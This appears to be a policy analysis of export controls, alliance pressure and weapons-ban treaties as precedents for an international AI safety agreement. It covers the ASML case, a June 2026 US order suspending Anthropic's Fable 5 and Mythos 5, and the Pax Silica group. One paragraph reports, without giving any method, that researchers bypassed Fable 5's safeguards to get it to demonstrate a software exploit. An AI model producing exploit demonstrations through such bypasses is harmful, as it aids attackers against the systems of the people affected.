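The American controls of October 2022 hurt American firms first, Lam Research most of all. Joe Biden raised immersion lithography machines with Prime Minister Mark Rutte at the White House in January 2023, and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, concluded the deal later that month. The Dutch rules of June 2023 required an export licence for machines that lay one circuit pattern over the last with an error of 1.5 nanometres or less, which covered ASML's three newest immersion models.

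ASML's sales to China then rose. In September 2023 the Dutch government issued licences that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024, and the company reportedly sent China 21 deep ultraviolet machines in October and 16 in November. China's share of immersion-machine sales rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent in 2023. The Dutch had not expected so many sales. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo confronted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in November, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded him as well. In January 2024 the Dutch government revoked licences for two models.

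Meanwhile the United States had applied its own export law to some Dutch machines. A foreign product normally falls under that law only if American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 per cent. In October 2023 the Commerce Department set the share at zero for immersion machines with an error between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres that were going to a plant that made advanced chips, so a single American part was enough to bring them under the law. The American rule ceased to apply eleven months later, when the Dutch wrote the same limits into their own law, and Dutch officials again decided whether these machines could be exported.

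The United States hardly used a stronger tool, the foreign direct product rule, on the Dutch. The rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or software, even if they contain no American parts. It dates from 1959, but officials seldom used it broadly until 2020, when they applied it to suppliers of the Chinese company Huawei. The rule could easily cover ASML. The company's light sources come from its subsidiary in San Diego, it makes its extreme ultraviolet machines under a US Energy Department licence, and the chips inside them were designed with American software. New foreign direct product rules in December 2024 exempted countries with comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan.

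### How much leverage the Dutch had

Dylan, who led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials about whether ASML had given the Netherlands leverage over the United States, meaning the ability to change or constrain a stronger government's decisions because it fears the weaker one will cut off supply. The interviews support the view that the Dutch would not have restricted immersion machines when they did without American pressure. No former American official said they had gone slowly for fear of Dutch retaliation. One called the foreign direct product rule a "pistol on the table", and several wished they had pushed harder and sooner.

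There is evidence on the other side. Alan Estevez, who ran American export controls, said in October 2022 that allies kept asking whether Washington had "skin in the game", and he presented the new rules as a down payment. The rules addressed a long-standing Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools helped Chinese factories make up for their lack of extreme ultraviolet machines. The Dutch also got time, since five months passed between the deal and the first Dutch rules, and ASML shipped machines under licence for months after that. Even the American rule of October 2023 may have suited The Hague, because the Dutch government could tell Beijing that Washington had left it no choice.

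Dylan answers that the United States would not have imposed the October 2022 controls unless it expected them to hold back Chinese chipmaking, that the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and that the generous licences ended soon after Washington noticed them. The last answer is the weakest, because ASML had already delivered the lithography machines, which can go on printing chips for many years. China gained from the delay whether the Dutch had forced it or the United States had chosen to wait.

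What held Washington back, on the officials' own account, was the alliance. Sullivan has said that "you work with them rather than coerce them". Some officials also worried that allies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. Dylan draws three conditions that a middle power would have to meet before a chokepoint gave it real influence:

1. The stronger state cannot easily find a substitute.
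2. Losing the supply would cost the stronger state more than it costs the holder.
3. The holder can survive retaliation, in the same supply chain or elsewhere, for as long as it needs to.

The third condition is the hardest, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a halt to ASML's deliveries would cost the United States 10 units and the Netherlands 8, so the Dutch threat looks credible. The United States could then withhold American components, at a cost of 1 to itself and 7 to the Dutch. That would bring the totals to 11 and 15, and the Dutch would have been better off not halting deliveries. The United States could go on to restrict cooperation in finance or defence, where the Netherlands depends on it even more.

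The study is limited to a single negotiation, and its preview does not give the number of interviewees. The former officials served in an administration proud of its alliances, so they have some reason to remember their restraint as a principle. They may also not have mentioned fear of retaliation because nobody expected the Dutch to retaliate. That would show that the threat lacked force, but not how Washington would have responded if the Dutch had threatened it. The 1982 pipeline dispute suggests what would have helped the Dutch. In that dispute, four large European governments refused to comply together, a French company could make the critical part, and Washington had exempted its own grain farmers. In 2023 the Netherlands was nearly alone, its main company needed American parts every month, and American firms had already taken losses.

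The Dutch case is somewhat encouraging for an AI safety agreement because it suggests that Washington could probably bring allies into a limit on chips, though this would take a year or more, during which companies would rush to sell. It gives little hope that the Netherlands or South Korea could get the United States to accept a limit on its own developers by withholding machines or memory. Some writers, including guywj in *The Future's Not Set*, propose that middle powers pool their control over supply-chain chokepoints instead.

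### The Claude Fable order

Washington spent nearly two years bringing the Dutch rules into line with its own, but it did not negotiate before issuing the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released the two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to selected partners who defend computer systems. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and covered even the company's own foreign employees.

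Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. Amazon researchers had reported the bypass that alarmed officials. In one case, they got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit a software flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested, down to its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it was also able to test the models.

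The order lasted 18 days. American organisations were the first partners to regain Mythos 5, after a decision on 26 June. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing a new evaluation of the diversion risks. Users had the models back on 1 July, though Anthropic's partners abroad were still waiting for Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It had also promised the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

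Allied governments had little to bargain with. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but this gave Britain no say in the order. At the G7 summit in Evian that week, Emmanuel Macron warned that France would not buy models if someone could "just flip the switch" overnight, and India's Narendra Modi asked for broad access, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). DW also quotes the German economist Clemens Fuest's estimate that Europe controls less than 5 per cent of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75 per cent for the United States. Canada's Mark Carney blamed nobody for the episode but said it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify", according to Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026).

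G7 representatives also asked Lutnick over dinner for a "trusted partners" scheme, under which approved countries or companies would keep access to the best American models. They argued that better tools would help allies defend themselves against China. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* described the talks as exploratory, with nothing agreed. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reported that some European researchers wanted a joint European effort to build frontier models, while others thought Europe could not catch up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

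The order's legal basis was weak. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country, even if it happens inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives two reasons to doubt that answering a prompt releases anything. The user never sees the model's weights or code, and the Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, but applied it to all foreigners. A company sued on 23 June.

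Jeffrey Kessler, who now runs American export controls, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not voluntarily share new models with it before release. OpenAI had already received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The parties to most AI safety agreements would want members to be able to stop a dangerous model within hours, as the US government can. But when a government acts through a private letter to one company, its allies have no rule to read.

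### Chips for the Gulf and for China

American chip rules for other countries have changed just as quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration divided the world into three tiers. The United Arab Emirates, India and Singapore were in the middle tier and objected to staying at least a generation behind the frontier. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May and promised a replacement, but in July 2026 Kessler told Congress there would be none. The administration has instead made deals with individual countries and companies. In November 2025, for example, the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors.

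The most detailed arrangement so far is a US rule for the United Arab Emirates that took effect on 10 July 2026. It accompanies a plan for a 5-gigawatt cluster of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that the rule moved the Emirates into a favoured group of countries, but advanced chips still need a licence unless all their users are on an approved list.

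| Buyer in the Emirates | Advanced AI chips without a licence? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes, but not state-owned companies or contractors |
| Two Emirati AI companies | Yes, until 6 April 2027, unless they "become US companies" or win an extension |
| Subsidiaries of certain large American cloud companies | Yes |
| Everyone else | No |

The rule does not define what becoming an American company means. It may require a change of ownership or only a change of headquarters, and the two Emirati firms have nine months to establish which. The deadline makes sense for the United States because it keeps the buyers careful about diverting chips. But a data centre lasts far longer than nine months, so an Emirati investor who builds one must trust that each renewal will be granted. Morgan Lewis expects the rule to become the template for other Gulf states and partners.

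China got more predictable conditions than some friendly countries had. Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has considered licence applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200. The volume may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), exporters must ensure that the chips serve no military or intelligence purpose and that no banned user has access to them, even remotely. Fenwick, another law firm, adds that customers who rent the chips may not pass on model weights trained on them to users whom the exporter has not disclosed.

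Washington also takes a 25 per cent fee on H200 sales to China while asking its partners to coordinate their controls. Pablo Chavez, an analyst quoted by the Washington think tank CEPA, calls this "discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington". Europeans made much the same complaint in 1982 about American grain sales to the Soviet Union. Defenders of the policy can argue that the H200 is a second-tier chip and that selling it keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. ASML could have made the same argument for selling its older immersion machines to China, but American officials worked hard to stop those sales.

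The United States has relaxed other controls in trade talks with Beijing. As part of its November 2025 deal with China, the Trump administration suspended for a year a new rule that extended its blacklist to affiliates of listed companies, according to Husch Blackwell's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*. Allies that give up Chinese customers at Washington's request therefore face the risk that Washington may later lift the same restrictions in a deal with China, after they have already lost the business.

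### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is Washington's main attempt to put allied supply chains into one framework. It covers minerals, energy, chipmaking, data centres and networks. *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, lists seven founding signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25, and a larger group had signed the separate American statement on AI. India joined in February, four months before the Fable order. At the ceremony, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state in charge, made the remark that Lokmat Times used as its headline, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*.

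Two of the most important chokepoints, the Netherlands and Taiwan, have stayed partly outside Pax Silica. The Dutch attended the first summit but had still not signed by April 2026, despite repeated American requests, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. Taiwan takes part without signing. The European Commission signed for the European Union on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), when European users were still locked out of Fable 5. The Commission may have signed because it thought it needed the United States more than ever, or only because signing required little of it.

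Pax Silica's founding declaration is not binding, so signing it required little of members. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* calls the group the best-placed initiative of its kind but found few tangible results by August 2026, one of them a pilot project in Panama for tracking cargo. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reports that Helberg has described the wider scheme as pre-approved, faster shipping for trusted partners, with cargo checks and AI assessments of risk. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) puts the Panama project at $50 million and a proposed fund at $250 million, and reports doubts about how Washington will pay for and oversee them.

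On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including India and Israel, signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Fewer than half of the group's members took part. The ten agreed to treat the protection of AI supply chains as a shared task, according to PTI's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Their aims include securing AI infrastructure, protecting sensitive technology and depending less on foreign suppliers, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026). The signatories will set up five working groups to coordinate this, but Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that they accepted no immediate trade restrictions.

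Pax Silica is looser than CoCom, which had a common list, a veto and a procedure for exceptions. Its members cannot block each other's sales and do not have to refuse any themselves. That makes it easier to join but much less useful to Washington, which still relies on its own law when it wants an ally's company to stop selling. The group has still met public opposition. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos protested against a technology hub that the group plans in their country, on a site the size of about 3,000 football fields.

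*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and of politicising and blockading the AI supply chain in the name of security. A newspaper commentary commits the Chinese government to less than a foreign ministry statement would, but it is a fair guide to how Beijing would react to a proposal for the signatories to inspect Chinese data centres.

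### Could a supply-chain club serve a safety agreement?

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would track new AI chips from the factory, and a system that already checks and follows cargo among chipmaking countries could do some of that tracking. Congress has considered a Chip Security Act that would make companies verify that their AI chips stay in authorised places (Chatham House, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, 2026). The resulting records could show that a treaty member's chips were all in declared data centres. Five working groups would also give officials from several chip-supplying countries a regular place to meet, which they would need in any agreement that limited compute.

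But the group exists to help its members compete with China. Its officials will know which parts Chinese firms are short of, and the Chinese government would not give them a list of Chinese data centres. Because an embargo needs information that one side hides from the other, the group is poorly placed to produce the count that both rivals must accept for a safety agreement.

During the Cold War, Western governments denied technology to the Soviet Union through CoCom while working with it in a separate group to control nuclear exports. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main nuclear exporters began meeting in London the next year to agree on conditions for their sales, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Soviet Union took part alongside the United States, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada, all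 of which also belonged to CoCom. It tolerated their CoCom membership because it had its own nuclear industry and, like the United States, wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

An AI version of the Nuclear Suppliers Group could include China and keep very large clusters of chips out of unmonitored places, while Pax Silica carried on separately. The obstacle is that Chinese developers badly want Nvidia's best processors, whereas the Soviet Union did not need American reactors. China would probably ask for the processors as a condition of joining. If the United States agreed, Japan and the Netherlands would see American firms gain the trade that they had given up. If it refused, China would be helping to enforce a shortage that hurt it most.

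China's dependence may shrink as its own chipmakers improve. Beijing would then have more reason to join the arrangement as a supplier, as Moscow did, and the other members would need its participation, because a third country they refused to supply could buy Chinese chips instead. The United States and its allies control most of the supply now, when China has the least reason to join, and they will have less to offer it later.

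## Alliance pressure against joining an agreement

Some governments may want to limit frontier AI before the United States does. If several U.S. allies began negotiating a treaty to do so, Washington could weaken it or keep them from joining, even without taking part in the talks. It has tried this with three weapons bans since 1997, with very different results.

The simplest form of pressure is a direct request, as when American diplomats ask an ally to vote against a text, stay away from the negotiations or insist on an exception. Alliance duties can also conflict with a treaty. A country that hosts another state's weapons, or plans to fight beside an army that uses them, may be unable to honor both the alliance and a treaty that bans those weapons. An ally may also stay out of an agreement without being asked, because it fears losing something its patron shares with it, such as nuclear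 protection, intelligence or access to an AI model. A government can refuse a request, and lawyers can sometimes resolve a legal conflict through the treaty's wording, but no wording can replace what the patron might withdraw.

### Landmines: allies join without Washington

In the mid-1990s, talks on landmines under an existing UN weapons convention produced only weak limits, partly because they required consensus. Canada, a NATO member, invited willing states to negotiate a full ban on anti-personnel mines outside that forum. They met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that let a two-thirds majority adopt a text, so the United States could not block it.

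At the 1997 talks on a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, the United States asked for an exception for Korea, where mines helped defend the approaches to Seoul. It also asked for a delay of several years and a definition that would allow the anti-personnel mines it packed with anti-tank mines. The conference refused, and Bill Clinton announced that the United States would not sign. That December, Japan, Australia and every NATO member except the United States and Turkey signed the treaty. South Korea, the ally whose defence relied most on mines, did not sign.

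The Mine Ban Treaty forbids members to "assist" anyone in a banned activity. This raised the question of whether a Canadian officer could help plan an operation in which Americans laid mines. The treaty allows no reservations, so Canada, Britain and Australia declared that merely taking part in joint operations did not count as assistance. Allies also disagreed over American mines stored on their territory. Norway had them removed, while Germany and Japan said the mines were under American control and not theirs to destroy.

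Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in the summer of 2025 that they were leaving the treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines heavily in Ukraine. There is no sign that Washington asked them to leave. Their governments said they needed every available means to slow an invasion, and doubts about American help can only have strengthened that argument. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in, so sharing a border with Russia does not by itself explain the withdrawals.

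### Cluster munitions: allies change the text

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many of these don't explode until a civilian touches them. Norway began talks on a ban in 2007, and negotiators finished the treaty in Dublin in May 2008. The United States stayed out of the talks but lobbied hard. During the conference, Stephen Mull, a State Department official, argued that the draft's ban on assistance could keep American warships from joining allies even in disaster relief.

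Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and others took part in negotiating the Convention on Cluster Munitions and demanded protection for their soldiers, which led to Article 21. It allows members to take part in military operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions. A member still may not use, make, stockpile or transfer the weapons itself, or expressly request their use when the choice of munition is entirely its own. In return, members must encourage non-members to join and try to discourage them from using the weapons.

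Eighteen of NATO's 26 members at the time signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions in December 2008. Campaigners feared, with some reason, that its exception for joint operations with countries outside the treaty would become a loophole. Earl Turcotte, who had led Canada's delegation in Dublin, resigned over a draft Canadian law that he thought gave soldiers serving with American forces far too much freedom. But the duty to discourage use had some effect. When Joe Biden decided in July 2023 to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, Britain, Canada and Spain publicly restated their opposition, though the shipments went ahead. Lithuania left the convention in March 2025.

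### The nuclear ban: allies stay out

The Non-Proliferation Treaty left American warheads in Europe and NATO's nuclear planning in place. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states adopted in July 2017, goes much further. It forbids members to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, to assist anyone who does, or to allow another state to station them on their territory. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey host American warheads, according to most public estimates, and would have to return them if they joined. Other NATO members that joined could probably not endorse the alliance's strategy of nuclear deterrence without breaking the treaty.

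In an October 2016 paper, the United States urged its NATO allies to vote against starting UN negotiations on a nuclear weapons ban, rather than abstain, and to stay out of any talks that followed. It warned that a ban could interfere with nuclear planning, training and the movement of American forces. Nearly all the allies voted no, and only the Netherlands abstained. The Netherlands was also the only NATO member to attend the negotiations, which it did because its parliament insisted. It then cast the only vote against the finished treaty, saying the text conflicted with its NATO obligations. No NATO member has joined the treaty.

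Sweden shows how the fear of losing military help can influence a state that is not an ally. It was outside NATO in 2017, when it voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Swedish newspapers then reported that the US defence secretary, James Mattis, had warned that signing would damage military cooperation between the two countries. In 2019 the Swedish government announced that it would not sign for the time being, and Sweden joined NATO in 2024.

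American requests had much less effect elsewhere. In October 2020 the United States wrote to governments that had ratified the treaty and urged them to withdraw. None did, and the treaty soon had the 50 ratifications it needed to take effect.

### What separates the three cases

| | Landmines, 1997 | Cluster munitions, 2008 | Nuclear weapons, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role in the alliance | Small, except in Korea | Moderate, in joint operations | Central to the American guarantee |
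| American aim | An exception for Korea and a delay | Freedom to fight beside members | No votes and empty chairs |
| Leading negotiators | Canada and Norway, among others | Norway and Ireland, among others | Austria, Mexico and other non-allies |
| Outcome | No exception, and most allies joined | Article 21, and most allies joined | No NATO member joined |

The best explanation is how much the allies' own defence depended on the weapon. NATO could do without landmines in 1997, and an ally that gave them up lost nothing that Washington supplied, whereas allies relied on American nuclear weapons for their protection. The comparison has only three cases, and it is easy to call a weapon central after seeing that nobody gave it up. But other evidence supports this explanation. The Philippines and Thailand, which have defence treaties with the United States but host no American nuclear weapons,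 have both joined the nuclear ban. The five countries that withdrew from the landmine treaty did so when mines became more important to their defence, without any new American request.

A second difference is whether the allies took part in the talks. Most NATO governments helped negotiate the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. By taking part in the Dublin talks on cluster munitions, they secured Article 21, which allows joint operations with states outside the treaty. The landmine treaty has no such clause, so they had to rely on their own declarations about joint operations. Most of them boycotted the nuclear talks and so lost any chance of an exception. One would have been hard to write anyway, because a treaty that let members host nuclear warheads would have prohibited very little.

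American pressure probably changed some votes on the nuclear ban. In 2015 most NATO members abstained on a resolution that set up a working group on nuclear disarmament. A year later, after the American paper, most voted against a resolution that went further and opened negotiations on a ban. But most of these governments had relied on nuclear deterrence for decades and would have stayed out even without the paper. American pressure and the governments' own views are hard to separate as causes. Kühn's *Germany and Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century* implies this by describing Germany as bound both by its dependence on the United States and by its own conservatism.

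### The June 2026 statement on AI

At a Washington summit of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, on 25 June 2026, the United States also asked its partners to endorse its view of AI regulation. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that the United States and 34 others signed the resulting Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. The signatories and the group's members overlap but are not the same. Japan and India belong to the group and signed. Estonia signed but became only an observer in the group (Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Minister Tsahkna*, 2026). Bahrain's ambassador signed in a separate ceremony with the Americans (nasser.bh, *Signing of the Joint Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Partnership*, 2026).

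MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised the text as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulations. The wording of the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is softer than this summary. In it, governments "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test and deploy "secure and trusted" AI. They "plan" to cooperate on energy, minerals and chips, "seek" to encourage private investment and will "explore" joint exports of AI technology. The statement does not forbid safety tests, licences or limits on training, and it gives no one the job of checking whether a signatory's laws are pro-growth.

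The February 2026 statement between the United States and India was firmer than the June text. Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, said that in the February statement both sides "pledge to adopt and mainstream" regulation that advances innovation, ANI reported. The June text only supports the adoption of such policies. The two passages are otherwise nearly identical, which suggests that Washington supplied a template and loosened it to get 35 signatures.

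The European Union's AI law still binds Estonia and every other member state that signed the June statement. Tanner and colleagues note that the EU postponed the law's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months this summer, while its transparency rules took effect in August. The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, seven months before the statement. A government that later wanted a strict training limit could agree to one without breaking the June text, though American diplomats would remind it of what it had endorsed. They may also go further. In August the State Department was drafting a letter that threatened to exclude anyone who joined China's AI organisation, which would add a penalty the signatories had never agreed to.

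### The American rejection of global governance

The June statement followed a broader American turn against international rules for AI. In March 2024 the United States had led a UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI with many allies' support, as EEAS's *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) shows. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a summit in New Delhi that the United States rejected global governance of AI. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented this rejection as the way to "real AI sovereignty". Days later Helberg told Congress that the United States would "resist the extraterritorial reach of censorship and burdensome regulations", according to New India Abroad's *U.S. pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*.

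Despite this rejection, the United States still takes part in international meetings on AI. It signed the New Delhi summit's declaration, along with China and more than 80 other governments, but the declaration was voluntary and contained no firm commitments. In July 2026 it also sent a White House adviser to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where the adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth. The European Commission's representative called for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom, Tanner and colleagues report.

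If allies were taking their positions from Washington, their signatures should have changed when American policy did. Mostly they have not.

| Text | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| UN resolution on safe AI, March 2024 | Led it | Many backed it |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Refused to sign | Most signed, Britain refused |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, November 2025 | Voted against | Most voted in favour |
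| Military AI principles, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not sign | Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and South Korea signed |
| AI Opportunity Partnership, June 2026 | Promoted and signed it | Japan, Estonia and others signed |

The Paris statement called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. More than 60 governments signed it, including China's, while Vice President JD Vance attacked Europe's "excessive regulation", according to Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025). The Prime Minister of Canada's list of signatories includes Germany, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Poland and the Netherlands. All six have defence treaties with the United States, and none seems to have suffered for signing.

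Britain was the exception, and its reasons are disputed. A government spokesperson denied that American policy had influenced the decision and said "this is about our own national interest", according to Tech Monitor. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports that the government objected to the text because it gave too little practical detail on global governance. This is almost the opposite of Vance's complaint. The objection may have been sincere, since Britain had hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023 and found the Paris text weak on security. It was also convenient for a government seeking good relations with a new president. A year later Britain signed the military AI principles in A Coruña without the United States.

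Only 35 of 85 countries signed the A Coruña text. Reuters reported that some delegates blamed governments' hesitation on strained relations between Washington and Europe. This is direct testimony that the alliance mattered, but it does not show that the United States asked governments not to sign. China's refusal to sign also gave countries a reason to hold back.

In November 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The United States and Russia were among the five that voted against it, while most NATO members voted in favor. But on another resolution in the same committee that autumn, about the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems, Britain and France joined the United States in voting no, and many allies that rely on American nuclear protection abstained. The allies were more willing to break with the United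 States over AI than over nuclear weapons.

### Did pressure produce the June signatures?

The June statement is the only text on which allies moved towards the American position, though it described policies that several of them already had. Japan had passed an AI law in May 2025 that promotes development and carries no penalties for companies, and India had chosen voluntary guidelines over a new law.

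Estonia had more to gain from access. In January 2025 the Biden administration's chip rule put the three Baltic states, all NATO members, outside the most favoured group of countries. The *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, protested that this would divide the European single market and hold back the three countries' AI industries. When Estonia signed the June statement, its foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, spoke of keeping pace with a new economic era and of being "involved in shaping the decisions". After being left out of the favoured group, Estonia had good reason to want to join the next arrangement, whether or not anyone pressed it.

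Access to models was an even more immediate concern that week. The order that made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was still in force when the 35 governments signed, and the G7 leaders had just discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Nobody has shown that Washington offered access in exchange for signatures, but an ally hoping to become a trusted partner would have seen without being told that refusing was unwise.

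Signing the American statement has not stopped governments from supporting safety declarations. In November 2026 Canada joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, whose signatories describe building AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available" as a common responsibility (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) lists Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands in connection with the call, along with developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Bahrain had signed the American statement less than five months earlier.

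On this evidence, American pressure has had a modest effect on which AI texts allies sign, and allies' own preferences explain most of their choices. But none of these texts committed signatories to much. A government could sign the Paris statement and the June statement without changing a law, so Washington had little reason to use its influence to prevent it. It would have more reason to do so if allies were considering a binding limit on AI training.

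### A binding AI treaty without the United States

A group of American allies could agree not to train models above a certain size and copy the landmine treaty's ban on assisting others. Read strictly, that ban would stop ASML from selling lithography machines, and South Korean companies from selling memory, to the factories that make chips for American laboratories. It might also stop an allied army from paying for an American model above the limit. The allies' own exporters would object first, and Washington would object too, as it did before the Dublin conference on cluster munitions.

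The obvious remedy is an AI version of Article 21 of the cluster munitions treaty. Members could supply non-members and use their models, but could not train such models themselves or ask anyone to train one for them. This would protect the alliance and probably win more signatures, but the treaty would have very little effect. Few American allies train models near the frontier, and their purchases of machines, memory and subscriptions help fund the developers that do. The cluster munitions treaty still mattered despite its exception because European armies had large stockpiles of their own to destroy.

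Without the exception, an ally would have to weigh the treaty against what the United States might withhold. At present that is mainly access to models and chips. Losing these would hurt, but they are not yet what protects Poland or Japan from invasion. Dependence will grow as allied armies and cyber defenders build American models into their daily work. An ally that joined a limit today might face only an angry telephone call, but in a few years its defence ministry may see the same limit much as it saw the nuclear ban in 2017. Allies that want to be free to sign would first have to keep a second supplier for the systems their defence relies on.

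## Bargaining between rivals across trade, security and AI

The United States can threaten to stop protecting an ally, but it has no such leverage over China. Each rival does, however, have trade, technology or materials that the other needs. A government can offer these to persuade its rival to accept a deal it would otherwise refuse. It can also withhold a deal that both sides would accept on its own until the rival gives way in another dispute.

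A government that takes an agreement hostage goes without the deal too. The threat works only if the rival wants the deal more than it minds the demand, and believes the other side can wait longer. Governments rarely admit to hostage-taking and usually call their demand a fair exchange. A rough test for hostage-taking is whether both would have signed if nobody had raised the second issue. Washington and Moscow tried both kinds of linkage on each other for decades.

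### Nixon, Kissinger and the arms talks

On the day of Richard Nixon's inauguration in January 1969, the Soviet government said it was ready to discuss limits on long-range nuclear weapons. Nixon delayed because he and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, thought Moscow wanted the SALT talks enough to help end the Vietnam War and ease the pressure on West Berlin in return. In April Kissinger offered to send an envoy, Cyrus Vance, to Moscow to open the arms talks if Vance could also meet a senior North Vietnamese official there, but he never got a proper answer. Congress, the State Department and several allies wanted the talks to start, and they opened in Helsinki that November without any Soviet concession on Vietnam.

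Soviet leaders faced a similar choice in May 1972, when Nixon mined Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port, two weeks before he was due in Moscow to sign the first SALT agreements. They received him anyway. Cancelling might have turned West German members of parliament against a treaty with the Soviet Union just before they voted on it, and Nixon's visit to Beijing that February had made the Soviet leaders keener on a summit of their own.

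A narrower link, between defensive and offensive missiles, did succeed. Moscow had wanted a treaty on missile defences alone, but Nixon refused to sign one without limits on offensive missiles, and in May 1971 the two governments agreed to work on both together. The Soviet Union got limits on the American defences it feared, in exchange for a freeze on launchers while it was building more of them and the United States was not. Both sets of limits concerned the same nuclear balance, and the same delegations negotiated them.

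In January 1976 Kissinger defended continuing arms talks in Moscow while Soviet-backed Cuban troops fought in Angola. He said that arms limits were not a favour to the Soviet Union that Washington could turn on and off. Jimmy Carter came closer to treating them that way when he asked the Senate to delay SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but Soviet troops stayed there until 1989. The two governments still kept roughly to the unratified treaty's limits until 1986, because each preferred them to an unrestricted arms race.

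### Jackson-Vanik: Congress adds a condition

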